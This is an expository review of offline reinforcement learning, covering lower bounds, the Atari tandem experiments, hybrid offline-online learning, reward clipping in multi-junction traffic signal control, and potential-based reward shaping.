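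Xiao and colleagues prove that no batch algorithm can do about as well in every environment as the best rule for that environment, although online bandit algorithms can achieve a version of this. Their proof uses two environments with two options each. Option 1 is better in the first environment, and option 2 is better by the same margin in the second. A rule that leans towards option 1 does better than an even-handed rule in the first environment and worse in the second, and a rule that leans towards option 2 does the reverse. Both leaning rules are still nearly optimal in the worst case, so each is the standard of comparison in the environment that suits it. Any single algorithm must have higher regret than the standard in at least one environment, and the ratio between the two regrets grows without limit as the log grows.

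The theorem compares regrets by their ratio. In the two environments of the proof, the even-handed rule's regret shrinks exponentially as the number of trials increases, so an algorithm can have many times the standard's regret and still lose almost nothing. The theorem rules out a universally best algorithm, but it doesn't show that batch learning performs badly when there is plenty of data on every option.

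The case for pessimism rests on what logs usually contain. Suppose the true mean of every option lies within $b_i$ of its average, and the agent picks the option with the highest lower limit, $\hat\mu_i - b_i$. The chosen option's true mean is at least its own lower limit, which is at least the best option's lower limit. That in turn is at most $2b$ below the best option's true mean, where *b* is the margin for the best option. So

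$$\text{regret} \le 2b_{\text{best}}$$

and nothing in this bound depends on how badly the log covers the other options. If competent doctors produced the log, the best treatments probably appear in it often, and this margin is small. The greedy and optimistic rules have no such protection, because one neglected bad option can fool them.

Optimism does better when the behaviour policy has tried all the bad options often and neglected the good ones. This is rarer when the well-tested options are chosen at random. With ten options, five of them well tested at random, the pessimistic rule's upper bound on regret is lower than the optimistic rule's with a probability of at least 99.6%. With two options, one of them well tested, that probability is only guaranteed to be at least 50%. The rule with the lower bound may not have the lower actual regret, so Xiao and colleagues also ran simulations.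 On 100-option problems, pessimism did better when the behaviour policy favoured the best or tenth-best option, and optimism did better when the policy had mostly ignored the good options. When the well-tested options were chosen at random, the share of problems in which pessimism was the best rule approached 100% as the number of options grew.

To prefer pessimism is therefore to assume that the options the behaviour policy neglected are bad. This assumption is often reasonable, but an agent cannot confirm it from the log.

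### Exponential lower bounds

In problems with many states, an agent cannot try everything, so it must generalise from the logged states to others, typically by assuming that values depend on relatively few features. In supervised learning, the problem is easy if such an assumption is correct. For example, if the labels are a linear function of *d* features and the examples cover every feature well, ordinary regression predicts accurately on any new data.

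Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020), in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?*, prove that batch reinforcement learning can require exponentially many samples even under strong assumptions. They assume that the Q-function of every policy is exactly linear in *d* known features, and that the logged data cover those features as evenly as is mathematically possible. In a problem with *H* steps, any algorithm may still need on the order of $(d/2)^H$ samples to estimate the value of one given policy to within a constant error. With 20 features and 10 steps, that is about ten billion samples.

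The proof again compares two environments that the agent must tell apart. Each step has *d*/2 ordinary states, which the log covers, and one special state, which it does not. The special state's features combine those of the ordinary states so that, by linearity, its value is $\sqrt{d/2}$ times as large as a value the agent can estimate from ordinary states. This amplification repeats at every step. At the last step, the ordinary states give a reward of +1 or −1, with equal probability in one environment and a tiny bias towards +1 in the other. With 20 features and 10 steps, the bias is one part in 100,000, and ten amplifications turn it into a difference of 1 in the value of the starting state. The agent needs billions of samples to detect so small a bias in noisy rewards.

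An agent that could act would learn which environment it was in after one action. The starting state is a special state, and by the paper's formula the first reward there is about 0.68 in one environment and 0 in the other.

The barrier applies to choosing a policy as well as evaluating one. If the agent must first choose between a guaranteed reward of 0.5 and entering this environment, it has to determine whether the environment is worth 0 or 1.

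*Exponential Lower Bounds for Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Zanette, 2020) shows that, in discounted problems that continue indefinitely, the number of logged state-action pairs needed can grow exponentially with the number of features, even when the data are noiseless and well chosen. The optimal action values are again linear in known features, and the agent sees the exact reward and transition probabilities of every logged pair, as if it had unlimited samples of each. A helper chooses the pairs in advance, knowing the whole class of possible environments but not which one is real.

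In one of his constructions, a safe action gives a reward of 0.5 and ends the episode. Every other action is a point in a *d*-dimensional ball, and almost all of these give no reward. A small region of the ball gives a positive reward in one version of the environment, which raises the best policy's value to 1, and no reward in the other. The location of the region differs between environments, so a log fixed in advance has to cover exponentially many possible locations. With γ = 0.99 and *d* = 21, that takes more than a hundred billion logged actions. An online learner needs 22 policies, because it can work out the region's location from how its first actions change the state and then try an action inside it.

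The batch learner can compute the location of the deciding observation in the same way, because the log contains exact transition probabilities, but it cannot collect that observation.

These are worst-case constructions, and both papers depend on a gap between the logged data and what the agent needs to know. Wang and colleagues also give two sufficient conditions for learning from a batch. The first is that the states and actions of the policy under evaluation stay close to the logged ones. Their bound on the squared error multiplies together a mismatch factor for each step, so a factor of 2 at each of ten steps raises the bound 1,024-fold. The second condition, completeness, is that a Bellman backup of any function in the agent's class gives another function in the class. Jiang and Xie warn that choosing a larger class does not guarantee completeness, because a larger class contains more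 functions whose backups may fall outside it.

*Offline Reinforcement Learning: Fundamental Barriers for Value Function Approximation* (2021) proves that data covering the individual states and actions, rather than just the features, can still be insufficient in large state spaces, even when the function class contains the true values and the problem has only three steps. Interaction does not always solve the problem either. *An Exponential Lower Bound for Linearly-Realizable MDPs with Constant Suboptimality Gap* (2021) proves an exponential lower bound on the number of samples needed by agents that interact with the environment, even when the optimal values are linear and the best action is clearly better than the rest.

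### The tandem experiments

Worst-case theorems don't establish how much interaction matters in ordinary tasks. Ostrovski and colleagues tested this on Atari games, extending the concurrent design of Fujimoto and colleagues. An active agent learns from its own play, while a passive agent trains on the same examples in the same order and plays only when the researchers measure its score. Both use Double-DQN, a form of Q-learning with neural networks, and at first differ only in their random starting weights. Training lasts 200 million steps of play.

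Across 57 games, the passive agents generally failed to learn properly from data that was good enough for their active partners. The same happened with other algorithms and simpler control tasks. After 100 million steps, the two agents preferred different actions in more than 75% of states on average. Their value estimates mostly matched for the actions the active agent took, but matched less well for the others. In about 12 games, the passive network strongly overestimated some values, and the overestimates grew during training.

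#### What causes the gap

To test whether bootstrapping was the cause, the team gave the passive agent the active agent's training targets in place of its own, so that both networks trained on identical inputs towards identical targets. The overestimation disappeared, but the passive agent still failed to learn effectively in all but the easiest games. Bootstrapping therefore amplified the errors but was not their root cause. The team believes the root cause is extrapolation error on rarely logged actions.

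Experiments that varied the data supported this account. When the active agent took random actions more often, the passive agent's score came closer to the active agent's. Randomness in the game itself, which sometimes repeated the previous action, had no substantial effect, presumably because it did not add new actions to the data. A larger store of past experience helped somewhat, but mostly delayed the decline.

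The passive agent's performance fell when it made several updates for each update of the active agent, so undertraining does not explain the gap between the two agents.

In a harsher version of the experiment, the team trained one agent normally, then copied its network. The original stopped learning but kept playing, and the copy trained on the resulting data. Although the copy began with a good policy and received unlimited data from that same policy, its performance collapsed quickly in all but the easiest games. It collapsed more slowly when it trained instead on a fixed store of the original's past experience, probably because that store came from several successive policies and contained more varied actions.

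The collapse also occurred without Q-learning's search for the highest value. The team trained the copy to predict the total reward that followed each logged action, which is ordinary regression with no bootstrapping or maximum. Its prediction error fell as it should, but performance still collapsed when the team used the predictions to choose actions. A network trained on this task from random weights never played better than chance.

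Unlike the impossibility in the theorems, this collapse is a failure of particular algorithms. The log from a good policy contains enough information to play well, since an agent could take the most common logged action in each state. The copy lost its skill because nothing in its training kept it near those actions.

#### How the gap closes

Next, the team let both agents play, and mixed some of the passive agent's own experience into its training examples. When 10% to 20% of the examples were its own, the gap shrank substantially, and with an even mixture it vanished. This is direct evidence that acting corrects the error, since the agent's own experience records what happens when it follows its mistaken preferences. The percentages are shares of the training examples, and the agent played throughout training to supply them, so they don't show that a batch agent could get by with 10% of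 the usual interaction.

Two other changes narrowed the gap without giving the passive agent any experience of its own. In the first, the two networks shared their lower layers, which only the active agent trained. With four of the five layers shared, the passive agent did as well as the active one. In the second, the passive network learned to reproduce the active network's values for every action, including actions not taken, which closed the gap in some games but not in others. Both changes require an agent that has learned by acting, so neither is available to someone who has only a log. The evidence on network size is unclear because the paper's main text reports a smaller gap for wider networks and a larger one for deeper networks, while its appendix reports the opposite.

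Ostrovski and colleagues conjecture that deep reinforcement learning is unstable on almost any fixed dataset unless it uses strong regularisation or other built-in assumptions. Their experiments support this for standard Q-learning on games, but they leave open how far regularisation can replace interaction.

### How much new interaction is needed

A log should reduce the amount of new data a developer needs to collect. In *Leveraging Offline Data in Online Reinforcement Learning*, Wagenmaker and Pacchiano (2022) study how few online episodes must be added to a given log to guarantee a policy within ε of the best, when rewards and transitions are linear in known features. For each policy, they divide the uncertainty that remains given both the log and the new data by the square of the policy's shortfall from the best, or by ε² if that is larger. The agent must explore until this ratio is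 small enough for every policy.

Rough data are enough to rule out a clearly bad policy, because its shortfall is large. Policies that might be nearly the best need precise data, which must come from new trials if the log doesn't already provide them. At the junction, the controller would use all or nearly all of its trials to switch the lights when the queue is long, which the log records once, rather than to hold them, which it records 200 times. Wagenmaker and Pacchiano give an algorithm that needs close to the minimum number of episodes, and an example in which combining a log with interaction works better than using either alone.

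They also distinguish finding a good policy from knowing that it is good. A pessimistic agent may do very well if the log covers a good policy, but it also needs data on the alternatives to verify that no other policy is much better. They prove that the coverage needed for the first task is not enough for the second. A hospital might thus obtain an excellent treatment policy from its records but be unable to confirm that it is excellent without a trial.

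Other theoretical work reaches similar conclusions about where to explore. *Reward-agnostic Fine-tuning* (2023) notes that historical data often miss a small but essential part of the problem. The algorithm in *A Natural Extension To Online Algorithms For Hybrid RL With Limited Coverage* (2024) adds the log to an online learner's data. Its regret bound has one term for the part of the problem that the log covers and another for the part left to exploration, and in simulations the agent explored the poorly covered part more. According to *Augmenting Online RL with Offline Data is All You Need* (2025), earlier work showed that a log with good coverage can reduce the leading term in the number of samples from about $1/\varepsilon^2$ to $1/\varepsilon^{8/5}$, provided the number of online samples is not large. At ε = 0.01, ignoring constants, the term falls from 10,000 to about 1,600.

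The saving can disappear if the developer keeps only the trained value function and discards the log. *Provably Efficient Offline-to-Online Value Adaptation with General Function Approximation* (Li and Zhang, 2026) proves that, in the worst case, an agent that starts with a Q-function whose error is small for every state and action still needs on the order of $H^3d^2/\varepsilon^2$ online episodes, for *H* steps and *d* features. An agent starting from nothing needs the same order of episodes. Values that are roughly right everywhere may not show which of two nearly equal actions is better. The theorem applies when the desired accuracy ε is finer than the error in the starting values, up to a constant.

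Li and Zhang's algorithm provably needs fewer episodes than learning from scratch if each starting value is either exactly right or wrong by at least some fixed amount. Li and Zhang suggest that robot mazes resemble this case, since a log may give accurate values for the starting positions it covers and badly wrong ones for the rest. In practice, starting values are rarely exact, so the condition is an idealisation. Wagenmaker and Pacchiano's agent has an advantage because its log shows which estimates rest on plenty of data, which a Q-function alone does not.

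New interaction can initially make performance worse. According to *Moment Matching Q-Learning* (2026), online fine-tuning usually starts with a severe drop in performance, caused by the shift from logged to newly collected data. *Online Pre-Training for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that wrong values from batch training can damage later fine-tuning as well as the initial policy, and adds a training phase between batch training and fine-tuning.

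The best starting policy also depends on whether the online task matches the logged one. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares optimistic policies, trained to seek high predicted rewards, with pessimistic ones, trained to avoid uncertain predictions. The most pessimistic policy did best after fine-tuning when the two tasks were the same, and the most optimistic did best when the online task had different rewards and dynamics. The pattern held in four further settings. The proposed method keeps a pool of policies and chooses among them during interaction, so the choice can wait until there is evidence for it.

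### Errors that the same batch can correct

Many errors in batch learning come from failing to use information in the log, and these can be corrected without new data. Jiang and Xie give an example with two actions and a single state that always leads back to itself. Suppose the behaviour policy chose between the actions at random for 1,000 trajectories of 20 steps, with rewards of 0 or 1, and a developer wants to evaluate the policy of always taking the first action. Importance sampling would almost certainly fail, because there is only about a 0.1% chance that any logged trajectory matches this policy throughout. But because the state never changes, the developer can average the rewards from the roughly 10,000 times the first action was taken, with a standard error of at most 0.005.

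Divergence is often another such error. Baird's example showed that it can happen without any sampling error, so more data of the same kind may not help. Changing the algorithm or the network may help, as layer normalisation did in tests by Yue and colleagues. Similarly, some of Brandfonbrener and colleagues' bandit policies copied random logged actions. The logs already contained enough data to learn from, but the policies needed a different training objective.

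To tell the two kinds of error apart, a developer can ask whether two plausible environments would both produce this log but call for different actions. In the two-state example, the network estimates the unfamiliar action's value at 5, but the log is equally consistent with a true value of 0. If both values are plausible, only trying the action can decide between them. The developer can still keep the agent from acting on the estimate of 5, for example by penalising the reward for actions missing from the log. With a large enough penalty, the agent stops in A and collects 1.5. If the unfamiliar action is really worth 5, the agent gives up a return of 4.5 and, because it never tries the action, gathers no evidence of its value.

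## Surrogate reward clipping in traffic signal control

Surrogate reward clipping changes the reward more simply than a penalty on missing actions, which depends on what the log contains. Wu and colleagues mixed in a second reward and capped it at a fixed level. They tested this in a simulation of traffic between 5:30 and 6:00 p.m. on a network of five junctions in a congested metropolitan area. This method was one of three changes they made to a standard algorithm, and the other two also contributed to the result.

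### Five junctions at rush hour

Local conditions ruled out many of the usual designs. The cameras that supply traffic data sometimes fail, and the junctions cannot rely on exchanging information while they operate. Drivers want countdown timers, so a controller has to fix the length of every phase at the start of a cycle. A phase is a combination of red and green lights that lets certain streams of traffic move. The five junctions have 5, 3, 2, 2 and 2 phases, and they share one cycle length so that traffic can flow from one to the next.

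A controller that plans a whole signal cycle at a time generates little data. A cycle on a major road can last 100 to 200 seconds, so the controller makes only 9 to 18 decisions per junction in a half-hour rush. If it decided every ten seconds whether to switch the lights, it would make 180.

Wu and colleagues first searched for a better fixed timetable using evolution strategies, a method that changes the phase lengths at random and moves the timetable towards the changes that reduce waiting. They ran 30 generations, each testing ten pairs of opposite changes in VISSIM, a simulator of individual vehicles, for a total of 600 simulator queries. The resulting timetable cut average waiting time by about 25% compared with the existing one. It needs no cameras, so it also serves as a fallback when they fail.

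The next stage adapted the timetable to the traffic using only logged data. It used MADDPG, which extends the DDPG algorithm to several agents. Each junction has its own actor, which receives only local traffic observations. During training, each agent's critic also receives the observations and actions of all the other agents. To a single agent, the environment appears to change whenever its neighbours change their policies. Including every agent's actions in the critic's input avoids this problem. The reward is the negative of the average waiting time.

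Wu and colleagues knew of Fujimoto and colleagues' work on extrapolation error, but they attributed the late decline in performance to overfitting, because the agent keeps optimising a reward whose estimates it cannot check. So they looked for a way to regularise the value function.

### Bounded action and batch augmentation

A controller that learns phase lengths from scratch can easily produce a much worse plan than the existing one, because the lights at neighbouring junctions must be coordinated. Bounded action keeps the fixed timetable and lets the controller adjust each phase by at most δ seconds. If the timetable allots 40 seconds to a phase and δ is 5, the phase lasts between 35 and 45 seconds. Its length can change by at most 10 seconds from one cycle to the next, so neighbouring junctions with which the controller does not communicate never face a large unexpected change. The limit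 also keeps every action close to the timetable that produced the log, which should reduce extrapolation whatever reward the agent optimises.

Batch augmentation gets more transitions out of each logged cycle. Suppose a junction has two phases and the sensors record the traffic four times per cycle. If the cycle had started at the second reading, the first phase would have been a quarter of a cycle shorter, and the traffic would have ended up in the same state. The log from that reading onwards can therefore count as an extra transition with a shorter first phase. In the paper's illustration, two logged transitions become five.

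This works only for the first phase, so it helps less at junctions with many phases. For those, Wu and colleagues train another network to predict the average reward within each phase, using every sensor reading as a training example. The estimates become less noisy but somewhat biased, because the formula leaves out the adjustments when weighting the phases. With a 5-second adjustment to a 40-second phase, the weight is off by about an eighth. A smaller δ makes the approximation more accurate but the controller less flexible.

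Augmentation may matter more than its supporting role suggests. The paper describes the log as state-action pairs sampled under a fixed-time plan, and mentions no random variation in that plan. If there was none, every logged cycle at a junction had the same phase lengths, and the raw log contained no evidence about the effects of other lengths. Augmentation would have supplied all such evidence, mostly about shorter phases. Without it, the method would have had to extrapolate the effect of every adjustment.

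### Deriving the clipped reward

Waiting time can be measured for one junction as easily as for a whole network. Let $r_{g,t}$ be the reward for the whole network in cycle *t*, and $r_{i,t}$ the reward for junction *i* alone. Wu and colleagues start from a mixture of the two:

$$R'_i = \sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t\left(\alpha\, r_{g,t} + (1-\alpha)\, r_{i,t}\right), \qquad 0 < \alpha < 1$$

If α is too small, each junction looks after its own queue and neglects the network. If it is too large, the local reward makes no difference. The best value varies between networks, and finding it takes repeated trials that a batch setting does not allow. They therefore put a ceiling $c_i$ on the local reward:

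$$R''_i = \sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t\left(\alpha\, r_{g,t} + (1-\alpha)\min(r_{i,t}, c_i)\right)$$

They suggest setting the ceiling $c_i$ at the second or third quartile of the local rewards. The second quartile, or median, clips the best half of these rewards to $c_i$, while the third clips only the best quarter.

Suppose α is 0.5, the network reward is −20 and the ceiling is −15. Three possible local rewards then give these totals:

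| Local reward | Mixed, no ceiling | Mixed, ceiling of −15 |
|---|---|---|
| −8 | −14 | −17.5 |
| −15 | −17.5 | −17.5 |
| −30 | −25 | −25 |

Without the ceiling, a junction that improves its own reward from −15 to −8 gains 3.5, enough to offset a fall of up to 7 in the network reward. With the ceiling, it gains nothing from this improvement, so only changes in the network reward count. A junction at −30 still has a strong incentive to improve. As Wu and colleagues intended, the ceiling directs the local reward towards junctions that are doing badly.

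The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, so the value function splits into a network part and a local part:

$$Q = \alpha\, Q_g + (1-\alpha)\, Q_i = \alpha\left(Q_g + \frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\, Q_i\right)$$

Here $Q_g$ is the expected discounted sum of network rewards and $Q_i$ that of the clipped local rewards. The factor α outside the brackets does not affect which action ranks highest. What remains looks like a regularised objective, with $Q_g$ as the quantity of interest and $Q_i$ as an extra term of weight (1 − α)/α. The weight is 1 when α is 0.5, and one-ninth when α is 0.9. Since no clipped reward exceeds $c_i$, the extra term has an upper bound:

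$$Q_i \le c_i\left(1 + \gamma + \cdots + \gamma^T\right) = c_i\,\frac{1-\gamma^{T+1}}{1-\gamma}$$

With a ceiling of −15, a discount factor of 0.9 and ten cycles, the bound is about −97.7.

The bound offers less protection than it appears to. Waiting time is never negative, so the local value could not exceed zero even without a ceiling. The bound also applies only to the true value of a policy under the clipped reward, so a neural network's estimate can exceed it. The ceiling does not remove the need to choose α, which still sets how much a congested junction counts relative to the whole network.

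### The ablation

Wu and colleagues trained versions of MADDPG with different components and plotted waiting time during training to see what each component contributed. Plain MADDPG never improved on the timetable it started from. Adding batch augmentation shortened waits. With augmentation but no clipping, however, waiting time fell and soon began to rise again, while the versions with clipping stayed stable.

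With all three components, waiting time fell about 15% below that of the evolved timetable. The two stages multiply: 0.75 × 0.85 is about 0.64, a total reduction of about 36% from the timetable in use. (The paper's own figures vary by a percentage point from place to place.)

The abstract also says that the framework needed only 600 simulator queries. This count covers the search for the timetable but not the use of VISSIM to generate the log for the second stage.

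### Whether the clip deserves the credit

The curves are decent evidence that surrogate reward clipping helped on this network. However, the method both mixes in a local reward and clips the mixed reward, and Wu and colleagues describe no run without the clipping, so the local reward alone might have produced the stability. They also don't report the values of α, $c_i$ and δ, the batch size or the number of random seeds. A reader therefore cannot reproduce the experiment from the text, or judge whether the differences between the curves are larger than the variation between repeated runs of one method.

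Mixing in a local reward helps an agent tell what its own actions achieved. Suppose each of the five junctions adds equal, independent noise to the total waiting time. The variance of the total is then five times that of a single junction, and a controller needs about five times as many cycles to detect the same local effect. A critic that sees all five actions can account for the neighbours' choices, but not for random arrivals of cars at their junctions. Bokade and Jin (2024) note in *OffLight*, a later offline study of traffic signals, that local rewards made training converge faster than a single global reward did. This doesn't show that local rewards protect against a late decline, but that explanation is plausible because a less noisy reward leaves less noise to overfit.

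Clipping itself may also help. When few cars happen to arrive during a cycle, the local reward is unusually high whatever the controller did, so an agent that maximises reward tends to favour the action the controller took. Capping the reward removes much of this bias. It also narrows the range of the training targets, which may give the network less of a trend to extrapolate to actions missing from the logs.

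But the same quiet cycle improves the network reward too, which has no ceiling. The ceiling on local rewards also ignores coverage, so an action that earned −8 in one lucky cycle and an action that averaged −8 over 500 cycles, with little variation, both count as −15. The local rewards come from the same log as the network reward, so they add no independent evidence about actions missing from the log.

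The clip penalises variation. Suppose one action always gives a local reward of −15, and another gives −5 or −25 with equal probability. Both average −15, but with a ceiling of −15 the second averages −20. An agent that prefers steady actions may well learn more steadily. However, variation in rewards is not a measure of how scarce the data are, since an action logged only once shows no variation.

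The earlier example of states A and B shows how clipping can leave the source of an error unchanged. If we cap every logged reward at 1, the value of stopping falls from 1.5 to 1. Going keeps its learned value of 4.5, because the network estimated that value for an action with no logged reward to cap. The agent still wrongly chooses to go, now by a wider margin.

Wu and colleagues plotted waiting times rather than value estimates, so it is hard to tell whether their unclipped agents overfitted, diverged or did both. A better test would compare the network reward alone, the unclipped mixture and the clipped mixture on the same log with several seeds. It would also track the critics' estimates alongside the policies' actual returns. If the unclipped mixture were as stable as the clipped one, clipping would be unnecessary.

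### Offline signal control since 2020

The paper has had little visible influence. Wu and colleagues posted it in May 2020 and have not revised it, and there appears to be no published replication. In his thesis, *Three Essays on Inductive Graph Reinforcement Learning for Scalable Traffic Signal Control*, Devailly (2022) wrote that offline reinforcement learning had "barely been mobilized" in signal control, and only for isolated junctions. He presented his own offline method as the first for more than one junction, although Wu and colleagues had trained controllers for five junctions on batch data two years earlier.

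I-Hau Yeh, a co-author of the 2020 paper, also co-wrote *A Robust and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Framework for Traffic Signal Control* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which does not cite the earlier work. Its agents again control five junctions in Vissim, this time on a road in Taoyuan, Taiwan. They train by interacting with the simulator, using MAPPO, an online algorithm in which the agents share a central critic during training. Their rewards are no longer clipped, but they still make small adjustments to phase lengths, in steps of 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8 seconds up or down.

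In off-peak traffic, the choice of steps determined whether the adjustments improved on a fixed timetable. These steps gave an average travel time of 124 seconds, compared with 129 for the timetable and 158 for evenly spaced steps of up to 8 seconds. This does not test Wu and colleagues' version of bounded action, but it suggests that the action design may have had more than a minor effect on their result.

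Huang and colleagues also found that interaction alone does not prevent one kind of overfitting. They trained agents on peak-hour traffic with fixed proportions of cars turning at each junction. In off-peak traffic, average travel times under these agents were 130 to 136 seconds, longer than under the timetable. When the team varied the turning proportions during training, the averages were 119 to 129 seconds. Wu and colleagues report results only for the afternoon half-hour, so their controllers may have had the same weakness.

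Of the later offline methods, A-DAC is the most similar to surrogate reward clipping, because it also changes the reward. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Road Traffic Control*, Kunjir and Chawla (2022) estimate a decision problem from the log and build pessimistic costs into it. Unlike a fixed ceiling, these costs respond to uncertainty in the data, lowering an action's reward when the log contains little information about it. In a later version, *Optimizing Traffic Control with Model-Based Learning*, Kunjir, Chawla and colleagues (2023) argue for using real traffic records instead of simulations, because the simplifying assumptions in simulations can make a controller inaccurate.

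Real records usually lack the reward that these methods need. Street detectors count vehicles but do not measure delay, so Li, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *A Fully Data-Driven Approach for Realistic Traffic Signal Control*, infer delay from the counts with a model of how queues form and clear. They built a simulator from a week of records at a 17-lane junction in Zhuzhou, China, and used it to generate 100 days of data under a policy that imitated the real controller. Their method updates values using only actions that appear in the log. Among its rivals were *DataLight* (2023), an offline method whose state and reward include vehicle speeds, and TD3+BC, which adds an imitation term to the TD3 algorithm. All the learning methods used the same inferred rewards:

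| Controller | Mean total delay |
|---|---|
| Fixed timetable | 6,256 |
| Adaptive controller designed by experts | 4,612 |
| Imitation of the log | 4,659 |
| TD3+BC | 4,603 |
| *DataLight*, adapted to this junction | 4,582 |
| Li and colleagues' method | 4,526 |
| Imitation, then ordinary actor-critic training on the log | 8,408 |

In the last row, imitation alone gave a delay of 4,659, and further training with an algorithm designed for live interaction raised it to 8,408, far worse than the fixed timetable. Li and colleagues attribute this to accumulated overestimation. The methods designed for fixed logs avoided such an increase, but the best one beat the experts' controller by only about 2%. Li and colleagues report the best model from training, so the table does not show whether any of the successful methods got worse later in training.

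Bokade and Jin used larger simulated networks, with 12, 16 and 196 junctions. Their logs came from several kinds of controller, ranging from random switching to a trained MAPPO policy. They modified two offline algorithms, TD3+BC and conservative Q-learning, to give more weight to successful episodes and to actions that the new policy would favour. Travel times fell in all three networks, but MAPPO still beat every offline method at every level of traffic, even though the offline agents' logs included MAPPO's behaviour.

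The results for Manhattan, the largest network, show why one metric is not enough to judge a controller. At medium demand, the better of the two Bokade and Jin variants had an average travel time of 423, against 574 for fixed-time control, which does not respond to traffic. However, its queues measured 945, against 757 for fixed-time control. The offline agents' queues were also longer at low and high demand, even though their training on a fixed log had rewarded shorter queues.

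## When a surrogate reward changes the best policy

Wu and colleagues trained their junction controllers on a mixed and clipped reward, but their goal was to reduce waiting across the whole network. The best policy for a changed reward may not be the best for the original one, and a batch agent cannot try both policies to find out. One family of changes leaves the best policy unchanged, but for the same reason it does little to reduce overfitting.

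### Shaping with a potential

Designers often add rewards to guide an agent towards promising states, but the agent may collect them instead of doing the task. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced some well-known failures of this kind to the form of the added reward. Klassen's (2016) lecture slides on that paper describe one in which an agent learning to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal rode in circles, because it received a bonus for moving towards the goal and no penalty for moving away.

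The safe form starts from a potential, a number Φ(s) that the designer assigns to each state. Every transition from *s* to *s′* then earns the extra reward

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Moving to a state with a higher potential usually earns a bonus, and moving back costs the agent what it gained. Over a whole trajectory, every potential after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so

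$$\sum_t \gamma^t\left[r_t + \gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = \sum_t \gamma^t r_t - \Phi(s_0)$$

provided that potentials are bounded and the end of an episode has a potential of zero. Only the starting state's potential remains, and no action can change it. Shaping therefore lowers the value of every action in a state by the same Φ(s), and the best action stays the best.

Ng and colleagues also proved the converse, that any other change, except rescaling all rewards by a positive factor, makes some policy suboptimal in some environment. A designer who knows nothing about the environment therefore has no other safe choice. More changes may be harmless for a particular task, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) characterises the full set.

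The theorem holds in every MDP, including the empirical one, so shaping all the empirical MDP's transitions leaves its best policy unchanged, however badly that policy would do in the environment. Suppose exact planning in the junction's empirical MDP gives holding the green light a value of 40 when the queue is long, and switching a value of 45 because of the one lucky minute. A potential of 30 for that state lowers the values to 10 and 15. Switching is still better by 5, and would be even if the potentials were the true values of all the states. An agent that plans exactly therefore overfits just as much with shaping as without it.

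### What shaping does to unlogged actions

The argument changes if some actions are missing from the log and the designer can shape only the logged transitions. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that a Q-learner with shaped rewards makes the same updates as one with the original rewards whose initial Q-values are each higher by the potential of their state. The two learners also choose the same actions if their choices depend only on the differences between Q-values within a state.

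With enough training, the values of logged state-action pairs stop depending on their initial values. Unlogged pairs never receive an update, so they keep their initial values and the potential affects them permanently.

In the earlier example of state B, the familiar action earns 1 and the log contains no trial of the unfamiliar one. If the value table starts at zero, the agent chooses the familiar action. But if B has a potential of 10, the familiar action's shaped reward is 1 − 10 = −9, while the unfamiliar action's value is still zero, so the agent chooses the unfamiliar action. Designers commonly set potentials to rough guesses of each state's value, which are positive when rewards are positive, so ordinary shaping can remove the safeguard that starting at zero gave the unshaped agent.

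A potential of −10 has the opposite effect. It raises the familiar action's value to 11, so the agent chooses that action even if the unfamiliar action's initial value in the table is 5. This is a crude form of pessimism about unlogged actions, because one lucky trial in the log undoes it once training has converged.

Training a neural network on logged actions also changes its value estimates for unlogged ones, so the effect of a surrogate reward is harder to predict. In *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021) found that a standard deep algorithm learning to control simulated robots by interaction did worse with shaped rewards than with the original ones. They attribute this partly to the change in reward scale.

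### Trading bias for variance

Apart from such side effects, a surrogate reward can correct overfitting only by changing which policy is best in the empirical MDP. This helps if the new best policy is closer to the best policy in the environment. However, the surrogate may also change the best policy when data are plentiful and there is no overfitting to correct, which is the bias term in François-Lavet and colleagues' decomposition.

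Mixing a junction's own reward with the network reward can correct a wrong ranking of actions, but it can also reverse a correct one. Suppose that in a log, holding the green light has an average network reward of −20.5 and switching has −20, although holding is actually better for the network. The junction's own reward averages −10 for holding and −11 for switching. An equal mixture gives −15.25 for holding and −15.5 for switching, which corrects the ranking. Now suppose the network averages are accurate, at −20 for holding and −21 for switching, but holding makes this junction's own drivers wait longer, so the local rewards are −12 and −10. The mixture then gives −16 for holding and −15.5 for switching, which wrongly ranks switching first.

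To see how often each happens, we assume that holding improves the network reward by 1 on average, with normally distributed noise that has a standard deviation of 4 in each cycle. We also assume that the local reward has no noise, and that holding improves it by 1 in one version and worsens it by 2 in the other. The table gives the chance that holding scores higher in the log.

| Cycles logged per action | Network reward alone | Mixture, local reward agrees | Mixture, local reward disagrees |
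|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 69% | 84% | 31% |
| 32 | 84% | 98% | 16% |
| 800 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | under 0.1% |

Mixing in the local reward helps as much as having four times the data when that reward favours the better action, but when it favours the worse one, more data make the agent choose wrongly more often. The benefit comes from the information in the local reward. If that reward were equal for both actions, mixing would halve both the noise and the true difference between the actions, leaving the first column unchanged. The clipped traffic reward relies on a similar assumption, that a congested junction's own waiting time is a good guide to the network's.

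### Blending in logged returns

Heuristic blending takes its second reward from an estimate of how valuable each state is. Cheng and colleagues developed it for agents that interact, and Geng, Pacchiano and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Offline RL by Blending Heuristics*, adapted it to fixed logs. Given a heuristic *h*, which is a guess at each state's long-term value, and a blending factor λ between 0 and 1, they relabel every logged transition with a new reward and a new discount factor:

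$$\tilde r = r + \gamma\lambda h(s'), \qquad \tilde\gamma = \gamma(1-\lambda)$$

(Cheng and colleagues use λ for the opposite share.) The training target becomes

$$r + \gamma\left[\lambda h(s') + (1-\lambda)\max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right]$$

so the heuristic replaces a share λ of the bootstrapped value. Potential-based shaping also adds a multiple of $h(s')$, but it subtracts $h(s)$ and keeps the full discount factor, and so leaves the optimum where it was.

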